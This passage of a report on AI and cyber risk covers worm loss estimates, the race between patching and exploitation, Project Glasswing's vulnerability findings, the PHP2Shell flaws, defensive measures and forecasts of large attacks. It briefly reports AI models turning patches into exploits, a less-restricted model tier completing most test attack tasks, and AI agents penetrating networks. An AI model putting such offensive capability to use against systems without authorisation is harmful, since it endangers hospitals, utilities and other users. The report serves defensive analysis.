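The Bashe scenarios show the opposite pattern in dollar losses. The United States bears $46 billion of the $85 billion in the mildest version, because the malware reaches more of its largest companies. Europe has more infected small firms, but each loses little revenue per day. Both accounts can be right, because a dollar total gives little weight to people who have little money. Ukraine's finance minister put the country's loss from NotPetya at about $560 million, which was less than Merck's alone but serious for a much poorer economy. Dollar totals also leave out harm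 to patients when hospitals close.

Insurance would cover only a small share of the losses, between 9% and 14% in the Bashe scenarios. Victims may also have to compensate their own customers. Surnow notes that US law is much less clear about whether the maker of the faulty software owes anything.

### What better loss data would settle

The most useful missing number is the cost per infected machine in a very large attack. With 30 million infections, CyRiM's figure of $2,800 per machine implies about $85 billion in damage, while NotPetya's $17,000 implies $510 billion. Investigators could narrow that gap after the next big incident by recording each victim's share of machines lost, days of disruption and sales later recovered. If companies that lost 10% of their machines suffered nearly as much as those that lost 90%, Halstead and Righetti would be right to discount the largest extrapolations.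 Repeating Crosignani and colleagues' comparison of customers would show whether a fourfold knock-on loss is typical or specific to NotPetya, whose victims included some of the world's largest suppliers.

Voluntary reporting probably won't produce such data. When the US Census Bureau tested a computer security survey in the early 2000s, fewer than half of the companies replied, and most of the others that gave a reason said they weren't required to. Better records in the future also wouldn't help with Sobig and Mydoom, the worms that matter most to the base rate. Researchers would struggle to repeat the NotPetya study for them because both spread before 2005, when US regulators began requiring listed companies to disclose major risks to their business.

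## Whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them

The damage from a worm depends partly on how many machines still have the flaw it exploits when it starts to spread. WannaCry spread widely even though Microsoft had released the patch eight weeks earlier, because too few customers had installed it. AI now speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits far more than it speeds up installing patches.

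### The race in steps

When a defender finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish it. Then every user has to install it.

Attackers can get ahead of defenders by finding a flaw first and using it as a zero-day, or by building an exploit from the patch and attacking anyone who hasn't updated.

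| Step | What AI does for defenders | What AI does for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches code cheaply, including code that nobody else has yet | Searches released software cheaply |
| Confirming and reporting it | Sorts the findings, though people still check many of them | Tests whether the flaw works; attackers have nobody to report to |
| Writing the patch | Drafts a fix, which programmers must check for side effects | Nothing |
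| Publishing the patch | Little | Turns some patches into exploits within hours |
| Installing the patch | Little so far | Helps find machines that still lack it |

Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to turn that patch into an exploit, the hospital is protected in time. If AI cuts their time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 19 days, even though its staff are no slower. The software's maker can't prevent this by writing patches faster, because the exposure begins only after the patch is released. Faster patches do shorten the time that a flaw remains a zero-day, meaning that no patch exists for it yet.

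By convention, people who find a flaw wait before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual wait as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. The wait protects users only if attackers can't learn enough from the patch to exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview wrote its Windows exploits by studying patches, so the 45 days now offer much less protection than before.

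### Why installation lags

Users were slow to install patches long before AI. In 2002 the computer scientist Eric Rescorla tracked servers with a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found more than two-thirds of them still vulnerable two weeks after the announcement. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the same library, was front-page news, and administrators of popular websites fixed it much faster, but about 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable nearly two months later. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, companies fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in firewalls and similar devices that connect them to the internet during the year, and took a median of 32 days.

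Some delay in patching is reasonable. Careful administrators test a patch first because it can break other programs, and a hospital can't restart a machine that a patient is using. Many organisations also don't know what software they run. When PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, needed urgent patches in October 2026, operators spent the day working out whether they used it, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

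Money explains much of the rest. Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC complained that organisations had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", putting off upgrades and running systems that their makers no longer supported. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

AI has meanwhile increased the number of patches that administrators have to install. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing for some time. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. Firefox's users had hardly any extra work, because one update contained all the fixes, but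 organisations that run hundreds of separate programs have much more, because each program now needs urgent updates more often.

### Why the danger might rise and then fall

The argument that the danger will rise and then fall depends on users gradually removing flaws from old software and developers catching most new flaws before release.

The length of the dangerous period depends on how quickly users remove flaws, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software in use contains 1,000 exploitable flaws and attackers can find 5% of them, or 50. After a strong model spreads, they can find 80%, or 800. Each month users remove a tenth of the remaining flaws by installing patches or replacing old programs. New releases add only 2 flaws a month, because makers search them for flaws before release. Attackers would still have about 240 usable flaws after one year and about 80 after two. The number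 would return to 50 after two and a half years. If users removed half of the remaining flaws each month, the same decline would take a little over four months.

Whether the dangerous period lasts months or years therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders install fixes. A model that finds flaws faster can't shorten this period by itself.

The most obvious objection is that some equipment never gets a patch, so a flaw in it remains until someone throws the equipment away. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and the control pages of corporate equipment. Sanabria considered these devices low-risk as long as they weren't exposed to untrusted networks. An attacker would have trouble using them to break into a company, but could use them to get further once inside.

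New code may also contain more flaws than the argument allows for. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Veracode that roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk. It also cites a demonstration by the password manager company 1Password that AI-written patches can create new flaws. If new releases in the example added 20 flaws a month instead of 2, attackers would never have fewer than 160 to exploit, three times as many as before the model spread. Veracode's figure is hard to interpret without the rate for human programmers, and software makers can have a model check the code before they ship it. But much AI-written code comes from people who don't have a security team to make sure that happens.

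Defenders may also find different flaws from the ones attackers find. Suppose each side finds 100 flaws in a program. The defenders' patches would leave attackers with 10 flaws if 90 were the same, but with 80 if only 20 were the same. Before AI, the overlap seems to have been small. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders found only about 6% of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year. That fits with the NSA's use of EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw, for at least five years.

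People who search with similar models should find the same flaws more often, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published 7,349 entries by November 2. It had marked about 1,650 of them, more than a fifth, as duplicates, up from 2 in early September. This is good news for defenders if most of the duplicates are flaws that other people found independently, but some may be repeats within Anthropic's own search. The ledger also doesn't show which flaws attackers have found and kept secret.

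### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced about 150 more on June 2. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, as well as companies whose code many others use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

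Within the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than human testers'. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July. It said the true impact was probably at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

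These are counts of flaws found, and it is much harder to learn how many the partners have fixed. Companies can repair their own code quickly. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for business customers, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. Open-source projects depend largely on volunteers and have patched flaws much more slowly. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

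In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has since followed the ledger closely. On November 2 it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, which Garrity called a "staggering failure".

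The comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without confirmation of a fix, so by its count maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws reported to them. The ledger may also miss fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the same time. The totals can fall as well as rise, and three were lower in November than in October, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Even the highest count of fixes is small compared with the number of findings.

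Garrity's point about quality is stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all as low severity. False and trivial reports take up time that volunteers could spend on dangerous flaws. An attacker with the same model can discard whatever doesn't work and use the rest without anyone else's agreement.

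VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This could mean either that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that Glasswing got patches to users before attackers took an interest. The figure excludes the thousands of findings that are still secret.

Anthropic has since widened access for vetted security professionals, who can use its models with fewer safeguards. In one test of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards on the tier meant for defensive work blocked 46. The tier for people with permission to attack a system blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defenders sometimes need the less restricted tier because the surest way to learn whether a flaw matters is to exploit it. Halstead and Righetti surveyed forecasters and experts, who expected that giving defenders a head start would reduce the risk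 from worms, though several doubted that four months would be enough.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency patches for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let someone without an account run code on a web server. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

People had already seen one of the PHP flaws in 2024. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) traces its history to an outside audit that year. Nobody then knew how to take over a server with it. The engineers feared that any fix would break other people's software, and few of them understood that part of the code well enough to choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months, until AI companies reviewed the code and raised the alarm in August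 2026 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). AI helped to show that the known bug was dangerous, but choosing a safe fix was still slow work for a few specialists, and the patches came about two months later.

Details of the PHP flaws leaked a day before the patches were due, and the foundation had to publish early, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak, because the first recorded attempt to exploit them came on October 17. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated.

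By October 26, nobody had reported the expected mass exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit them, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers had broken into decoy servers, but a researcher had set these up in a way that made the attack easier. Palo Alto's researchers withdrew an earlier statement that linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

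Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit and the exploits circulating in public didn't work. But specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits had a working exploit within days of the patch, which they kept private. The firm's chief executive, Dan Guido, called it "production-grade" and said it could take full control of servers with ordinary settings. If Guido is right, it comes close to GovAI's definition of an elite exploit, and a criminal group with the same skill could have used a similar one while many servers were still unpatched.

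The speed of the response probably helped too. How much it helped matters for the future, because an emergency on this scale needs attention from governments and newspapers, and they can't give it to each of the thousands of flaws that appear every month. On November 19 PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). In December Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). An organisation that rushed to patch and then suffered no attack can't easily tell whether the patch prevented one.

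### Defences that depend less on a race

The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems under attack. They can add sensors, change the design and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Several defences use this advantage, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

Automatic updates have strong support where they are practical. Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared web browsers in 2009 and found that 97% of Chrome users, whose browser updated itself silently, had the newest version within three weeks, compared with 24% of Opera users, who had to reinstall the program. But a bad automatic update also reaches everyone quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Attackers can also hijack the update system itself, as NotPetya's creators did with M.E.Doc. Software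 makers can limit both dangers by sending an update to a small group first, though that gives attackers more time to study the update before everyone has it.

Network separation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. The National Audit Office concluded that NHS organisations could have kept WannaCry out by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the patch. NotPetya, by contrast, reached multinational companies through offices in Ukraine that were connected to the rest of the companies' networks. But nominal separation isn't enough, and Booz Allen's AI agents got from the edge of a test network to its industrial controls in about 15 minutes.

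Safer programming languages remove whole classes of flaws. In older languages such as C, a programmer's mistake can let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes. At least one of the two PHP flaws was a memory error in a program written in C. Google began writing more of the new code for its Android phone system in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This is good evidence that using safer languages for new code can work without rewriting all the old code, but it took five years at one of the world's richest companies. Anthropic suggests that AI could translate old programs into safer languages, which would speed up the change if the translations prove reliable.

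Tested backups limit the damage when other defences fail. NotPetya wiped nearly all of the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network. Maersk had backups of most of its other servers but not of these, which it had relied on to copy one another. It rebuilt the network from the only surviving copy, on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Companies can avoid depending on such luck by keeping backups offline and practising restoring them. Backups don't protect against theft, though, and many criminals now threaten to publish stolen data instead of encrypting it.

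Hospitals and small organisations often know about these measures but lack the staff to carry them out. Warnings alone have a mixed record. Before WannaCry, the NHS's IT body told hospitals to patch, and many didn't. In an experiment after Heartbleed, researchers notified the operators of some vulnerable servers but not others, and the notified group patched nearly 50% more often. A personal message about a specific machine seems to work better than a general alert, and AI could make such messages easier to produce. Britain has allocated £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. An earlier pilot on government systems found hundreds of potential problems. It is not yet clear whether a hospital with two IT staff could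 fix the problems that the agents find.

### Measurements that would show who is gaining

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether defenders are ahead of attackers, because it rises whenever someone spends more on searching. National agencies could instead publish, for each serious flaw, the date of the first working exploit and the share of machines patched by each day. Exposure is then the sum of the machines still unpatched on each day after the exploit appeared. If exposure falls from one year to the next, defenders are gaining, even if the number of flaws doubles.

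Researchers could measure how often defenders' models find the same flaws that attackers use. They could collect the zero-days that attackers used over six months and give the unpatched code to models trained before those flaws became public, with a budget that a software maker could afford. If the models found 80% of the flaws, makers could have prevented most of those attacks by searching first. A result of 20% would mean that the models miss most of the flaws attackers use, which would greatly weaken the argument that defenders can find and fix flaws first.

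Software makers could learn whether new releases are getting safer by searching each one for flaws with the same model and budget. The model has to stay the same because a better one finds more flaws even when the code is improving. Open-source projects could report how many days pass between a confirmed report and a patch, and what share of AI-written reports are correct.

Hospitals, water utilities and other essential services could also count their machines that no longer receive patches from the makers. If that number stays the same, these services will remain at risk no matter how quickly everyone else updates.

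## How forecasting teams put a probability on a large attack

Very large cyberattacks are too rare for anyone to calculate the chance of the next one from past cases alone, so most published probabilities are judgments by people who have weighed the evidence. One of the clearest comes from Sentinel, a small team that watches for early signs of global catastrophes. On April 20, 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Sentinel's forecasters estimated a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year.

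### From the news to a number

Sentinel collects millions of news items a week. Language models first pick out the important ones, then the team studies these and estimates the probability of what might follow. The people listed on its newsletter's page include a researcher on uncertainty, an AI policy researcher and a superforecaster (someone with a very accurate record in forecasting tournaments) who studied medicine. None is described as a security specialist. They are experts in estimating probabilities from mixed evidence, and they rely on others to judge how good an exploit is.

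Sempere (2026) lists the news behind the April forecast. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, which did very slightly worse than its predecessor on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had announced a security model for vetted users. The Bank of England was testing what AI could do to the financial system, and German banks were examining the risks from Mythos. The forecasters then answered three questions about the year ending April 20, 2027.

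| Question | Pooled answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will a cyberattack or campaign cause over $15 billion in damage? | 14% | 5% to 25% |
| Will one cause the S&P 500 to close at least 27% lower within ten trading days? | 1.6% | 1% to 3.5% |
| What is the 95th percentile of the damage from an attack or campaign? | $78 billion | $10 billion to $300 billion |

The S&P 500 is an index of large American companies' share prices. It fell that far that fast in October 1987 and has rarely done so at any other time. The index is public, so this question avoids most of the difficulty of adding up losses, but someone would still have to decide whether the cyberattack caused the fall.

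The 95th percentile is the amount that a forecaster thinks the damage has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A forecaster who answers $78 billion thinks there is a 95% chance that the damage will be lower, and most of that probability may come from outcomes with no very large attack.

### What the 14% covers

Sentinel's question covers all cyberattacks, including worms and thefts in which AI plays no part. The 14% is therefore an estimate of the total risk, including whatever the forecasters think AI adds, and not of the chance of an AI-assisted attack.

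The range of 5% to 25% probably runs from the lowest individual forecast to the highest, rather than being a confidence interval. Sentinel doesn't define its ranges, but in the same issue it mentions a forecaster who gave 7% on another question, and 7% is also the top of that question's range. If the 5% to 25% range works the same way, the most worried forecaster thought a $15 billion attack was five times as likely as the least worried one did, after reading the same news.

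The forecasters cited three email worms of the early 2000s, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as precedents. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability by adding one to the number of years in which the event happened and dividing by the total number of years plus two. Three such years out of the 28 from 1998 to 2025 give 4/30, or about 13%. Sempere doesn't report that anyone used this rule, but the result is so close to the 14% forecast that the forecasters need not have added much for AI.

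The precedents are also the estimate's weak point. Halstead and Righetti argue that the early damage totals are at least ten times too high. If they are right, no attack since 1998 has reached $15 billion, and the same rule gives a probability of 1/30, or about 3%. A forecaster who accepted their argument would have to assume that AI more than quadruples the risk to reach 14%.

The published question also has no rule for counting the damage. Constantin reports that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put its direct costs from a 2025 attack at about £196 million, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the attack helped keep national economic growth down to 0.1% that quarter. If an attack caused $5 billion in direct losses and another $15 billion in losses to customers, the answer to Sentinel's question would depend on which losses the judge included.

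The pooled answers imply expected damage of at least $5.25 billion a year, before counting attacks that cause less than $15 billion. This is about eight times the average yearly cost of major worms since 2009. A 5% chance of at least $78 billion in damage contributes at least $3.9 billion, and a 9% chance of damage between $15 billion and $78 billion contributes at least $1.35 billion. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from the 5% tail, where the forecasters had the least evidence and their answers differed thirtyfold.

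### How several answers become one

A team that publishes a single number has to combine its members' answers, and the method can change the result substantially. Sempere summarizes the answers on damage with an "aggregate" of $78 billion and a median of $100 billion. The aggregate may be a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, such as the fifth root for five answers.

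Five invented answers reproduce all the published figures. Suppose the forecasters said $10 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion, $160 billion and $300 billion.

- The median is $100 billion.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of 10 × 60 × 100 × 160 × 300, which is $78 billion.
- The ordinary average is $126 billion.

The geometric mean is lower than the median here because it depends on ratios. The lowest answer is a tenth of the middle one, while the highest is only three times the middle one, so the lowest answer affects the geometric mean more. The $300 billion answer has the most influence on an ordinary average because it is furthest from the middle answer in dollars.

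Because probabilities can't go above 100%, forecasters first convert each one into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Forecasters then take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back into a probability.

In a 2024 exercise on catastrophes, six members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group related to Sentinel, estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published these answers and a pooled estimate of 9.7%, which is the geometric mean of the odds. The median is 13% and the ordinary average is 17%.

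The geometric mean reflects how extreme each forecast is, so someone with a strong reason for an extreme answer can move the result. The median protects against a careless answer or a typing error. If the Samotsvety member who said 1% had said 0.01%, the median would have stayed at 13%, but the geometric mean would have halved to under 5%. Few people can tell 1% from 0.01% by judgement alone, so the geometric mean's sensitivity to that difference is a weakness when forecasting rare events.

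Sentinel doesn't explain in its April forecasts how it pools them. A geometric mean easily fits the $78 billion figure, and Sentinel's sister group uses that method. The figure isn't the median, which Sentinel gives separately as $100 billion, and it is very unlikely to be an ordinary average. With that median and answers from $10 billion to $300 billion, an average that low would need at least eleven forecasters, nearly half of them at or near the bottom of the range. Sentinel does use medians for some questions, and a week earlier it had corrected its "median of medians" for the arrival of superintelligence from 2039 to 2031. A team that publishes every week will make some mistakes, and readers could catch more of them if Sentinel printed the individual answers, as Samotsvety did.

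The choice between the median and the pooled figure affects how likely the largest attacks appear. The median answer was $100 billion, so at least half of the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance to damage of $100 billion or more. Someone who read only the pooled figure would conclude that the team put the chance below 5%.

### An estimate from April

Since Sentinel made its forecast, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, several models have overtaken Mythos Preview, and hackers have stolen $6.34 billion from Binance. No later Sentinel estimate for a very large cyberattack is easy to find, so the 14% reflects what its forecasters thought before these events.

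The team's 14% estimate from April would fall with the passage of time alone. By early December, 37% of the forecast year was left. If no attack has passed $15 billion by then (the Binance theft was well below it) and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance for the remaining months is about 5.5%. To return to 14%, a forecaster would have to believe that such attacks had become about 2.7 times as frequent as the team assumed in April. The events of the summer and autumn might persuade some people of that, but anyone who quotes the 14% in December without such an argument is overstating the team's forecast.

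In the previous week's issue, Sentinel's forecasters also estimated when an open-source model would match Mythos. Their central date was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The central date is slightly later than the August-to-November window that the AI Security Institute's measured lag would imply. The late upper end allows for open models taking much longer to catch up at writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was still far behind in July.

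### Losses under slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that tries to isolate the effect of AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median answers that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave between May 19 and June 10, so readers can see where the experts and superforecasters disagree.

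The panel estimated the financial losses that victims of cyber-enabled crime would report to the FBI under two scenarios for AI. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Reported losses in 2025 were nearly $21 billion.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
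| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These figures are the experts' medians. The difference in 2031, $24 billion or 52%, is the closest any of these forecasts comes to an estimate of the marginal risk from AI. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion by 2031 if progress was rapid.

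Surprisingly, the experts expected growth in losses to slow in both scenarios, though by less if AI advances quickly. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion. At that rate, they would reach nearly $84 billion six years later, well above the experts' median forecast even for rapid AI progress. The experts may have thought that the recent rise came partly from better reporting or that banks would get better at stopping fraud.

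The total is also a poor guide to a single large attack. Many respondents expected the extra losses to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, and therefore from a very large number of separate frauds. A worm that shut down hospitals and factories might barely affect the total if its victims didn't report their lost business to the FBI. Reported American losses are also a small part of the worldwide cost, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, including $100 billion of extra spending on defence, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

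LEAP's other relevant question is about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters put a 25% chance on it happening in 2031 or earlier. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of an event by then of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

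The two causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But a plane crash caused by a faulty AI system could also meet the threshold, since 50 deaths are enough without any financial loss. The 62% is therefore not evidence that experts expect a $100 billion cyberattack. Superforecasters, who are often more sceptical than specialists about AI risks, were slightly more worried than the experts on this question.

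### A question with strict rules

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The criteria for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) fill more than a page. On this question, 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts, about five each as they revised their answers, from December 19, 2025, to July 1, 2026. The initiative, which has since closed, combined the forecasts using a "primary aggregation method" that is not explained in its archive.

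The answer was "yes" only if the attackers made substantial use of AI, a government agency or established security company linked them to a state, and the attack disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries. Even a two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million could be enough disruption. Pure espionage didn't count, nor did a shutdown that the victim ordered as a precaution.

The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "no". Sentinel's 14% was for an attack 15,000 times as costly as RAND's $1 million example, but RAND's question required all three conditions to be met together. Sentinel's forecast also covered the full year ahead, whereas the 4% was the last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any time remained for an attack. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance over the whole six months.

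The rules exclude some events that most people would call serious. Britain and the EU blamed Russian intelligence for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people, according to Constantin. Even if it had succeeded with AI's help, it would not have counted, because Poland isn't one of the 19 listed countries. The October 2026 attack on the European Commission came too late for the question, but it would not have counted anyway, because Belgium isn't on the list either.

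The rules on AI's role, by contrast, are lenient. They require only credible reports that call an attack "AI-enabled" or "AI-assisted", not proof that AI made a difference. This is practical because investigators can seldom prove more, but it makes the result depend on the wording of press releases. The question would stay at "no" if nobody found out that the attacker had used an open-weight model, and a security company that tends to mention AI in its reports could help turn it to "yes".

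### Ransomware in Britain

In the spring of 2025 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, asked its forecasters about ransomware in Britain. Its report, *UK Ransomware forecasts* (2025), gives a central estimate of 341 attacks reported to the NCSC in the year to August 2025, with an 80% interval of 276 to 431. The report quotes the forecasters' reasoning at length but doesn't explain how the Centre combined their answers.

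Most forecasters started from the recent record. The NCSC had received 297 reports in one year and 317 in the next, so they expected another small rise. They then allowed for a larger one, mainly because of AI.

To measure the effect of AI, the forecasters answered the question again, assuming that a model would solve at least 30% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, before the end of August. They gave this a 39% chance. Their estimate rose by only 12 attacks, from 341 to 353. The original estimate already includes the possibility that a model succeeds, so the implied figure for a year without that success is about 333, and the gap between the two cases is nearer 20. The forecasters' main explanation for this still small gap was that a model released in the summer could do little to change a total that would close in August.

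One forecaster was 95% sure that a model able to pass the Cybench threshold would exist by the deadline, but gave the question as written only 45%, because it depended on a public scoreboard that was seldom updated. The 45% is therefore a poor measure of the AI progress this forecaster expected.

The forecasters also gave a 13% chance that a ransomware attack would knock out part of Britain's critical infrastructure for seven days or more in the roughly four months that remained. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 25%. One forecaster judged that four past attacks would have qualified, about one every two years, which gave 17% for four months. Another counted six and got nearly 23%. Others gave lower probabilities because a week is a very long outage. The forecasters disagreed partly because nobody could say for certain which past attacks met the definition.

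### What "highly likely" means

Government analysts usually give their forecasts in words. In its annual review of November 3, 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Reuters, *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*, in The Jerusalem Post). The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber" for their geopolitical goals by 2028 (quoted in Constantin).

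These words have official numerical meanings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a scale called the Probability Yardstick.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
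| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The NCSC applies the scale to every judgement and prediction its assessment team makes, so the chance of the ransomware attack is about 80% to 90%. If the risk is the same in both years, that is roughly 55% to 68% a year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the agency had used the weaker word "likely", or 55% to 75%, when predicting that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

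NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. On the official scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in three or one in four, which is higher than many readers would take the word to mean.

The analysts prefer words to numbers because they seldom have the data to justify a figure such as 83%. They can also add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence to show how solid the evidence is, which a forecasting team's percentage doesn't show on its own. For example, they can call an event "highly likely" with low confidence if they lean strongly towards that view but one new report could change their minds.

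According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessment team draws on classified intelligence as well as material from industry, universities and public sources. This access is its great advantage over the other forecasters. However, outsiders can't examine the classified evidence or see how far individual analysts disagreed before they settled on a word for the probability.

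The 80% to 90% probability in the ransomware judgement also covers minor attacks, because the judgement specifies no minimum loss or length of outage. Britain's critical infrastructure covers thirteen sectors, including food, health and local water supplies, and criminals regularly attack organisations in them. If a gang used malware with an AI component against a single hospital, the prediction would probably come true even if staff restored everything that afternoon.

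### Getting from these forecasts to the risk from AI

The five producers asked about such different events that their percentages can't be ranked from calm to alarmed.

| Producer | Who answers | How answers are combined | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Its own small team | Not stated; a geometric mean fits | Any cyberattack or campaign over $15 billion, in the year to April 2027 | 14% |
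| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | Median of each group | Losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion or $70 billion (experts) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 67 forecasters on a public platform | Method not explained | AI-enabled state attack that disrupts infrastructure in 19 countries, by July 2026 | 4% at closing |
| Swift Centre | Its own forecasters | Not stated | Week-long ransomware outage of British infrastructure, by August 2025 | 13% |
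| NCSC | Government analysts | Shared judgement, expressed in set terms | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on British infrastructure, by 2028 | "Highly likely" (80% to 90%) |

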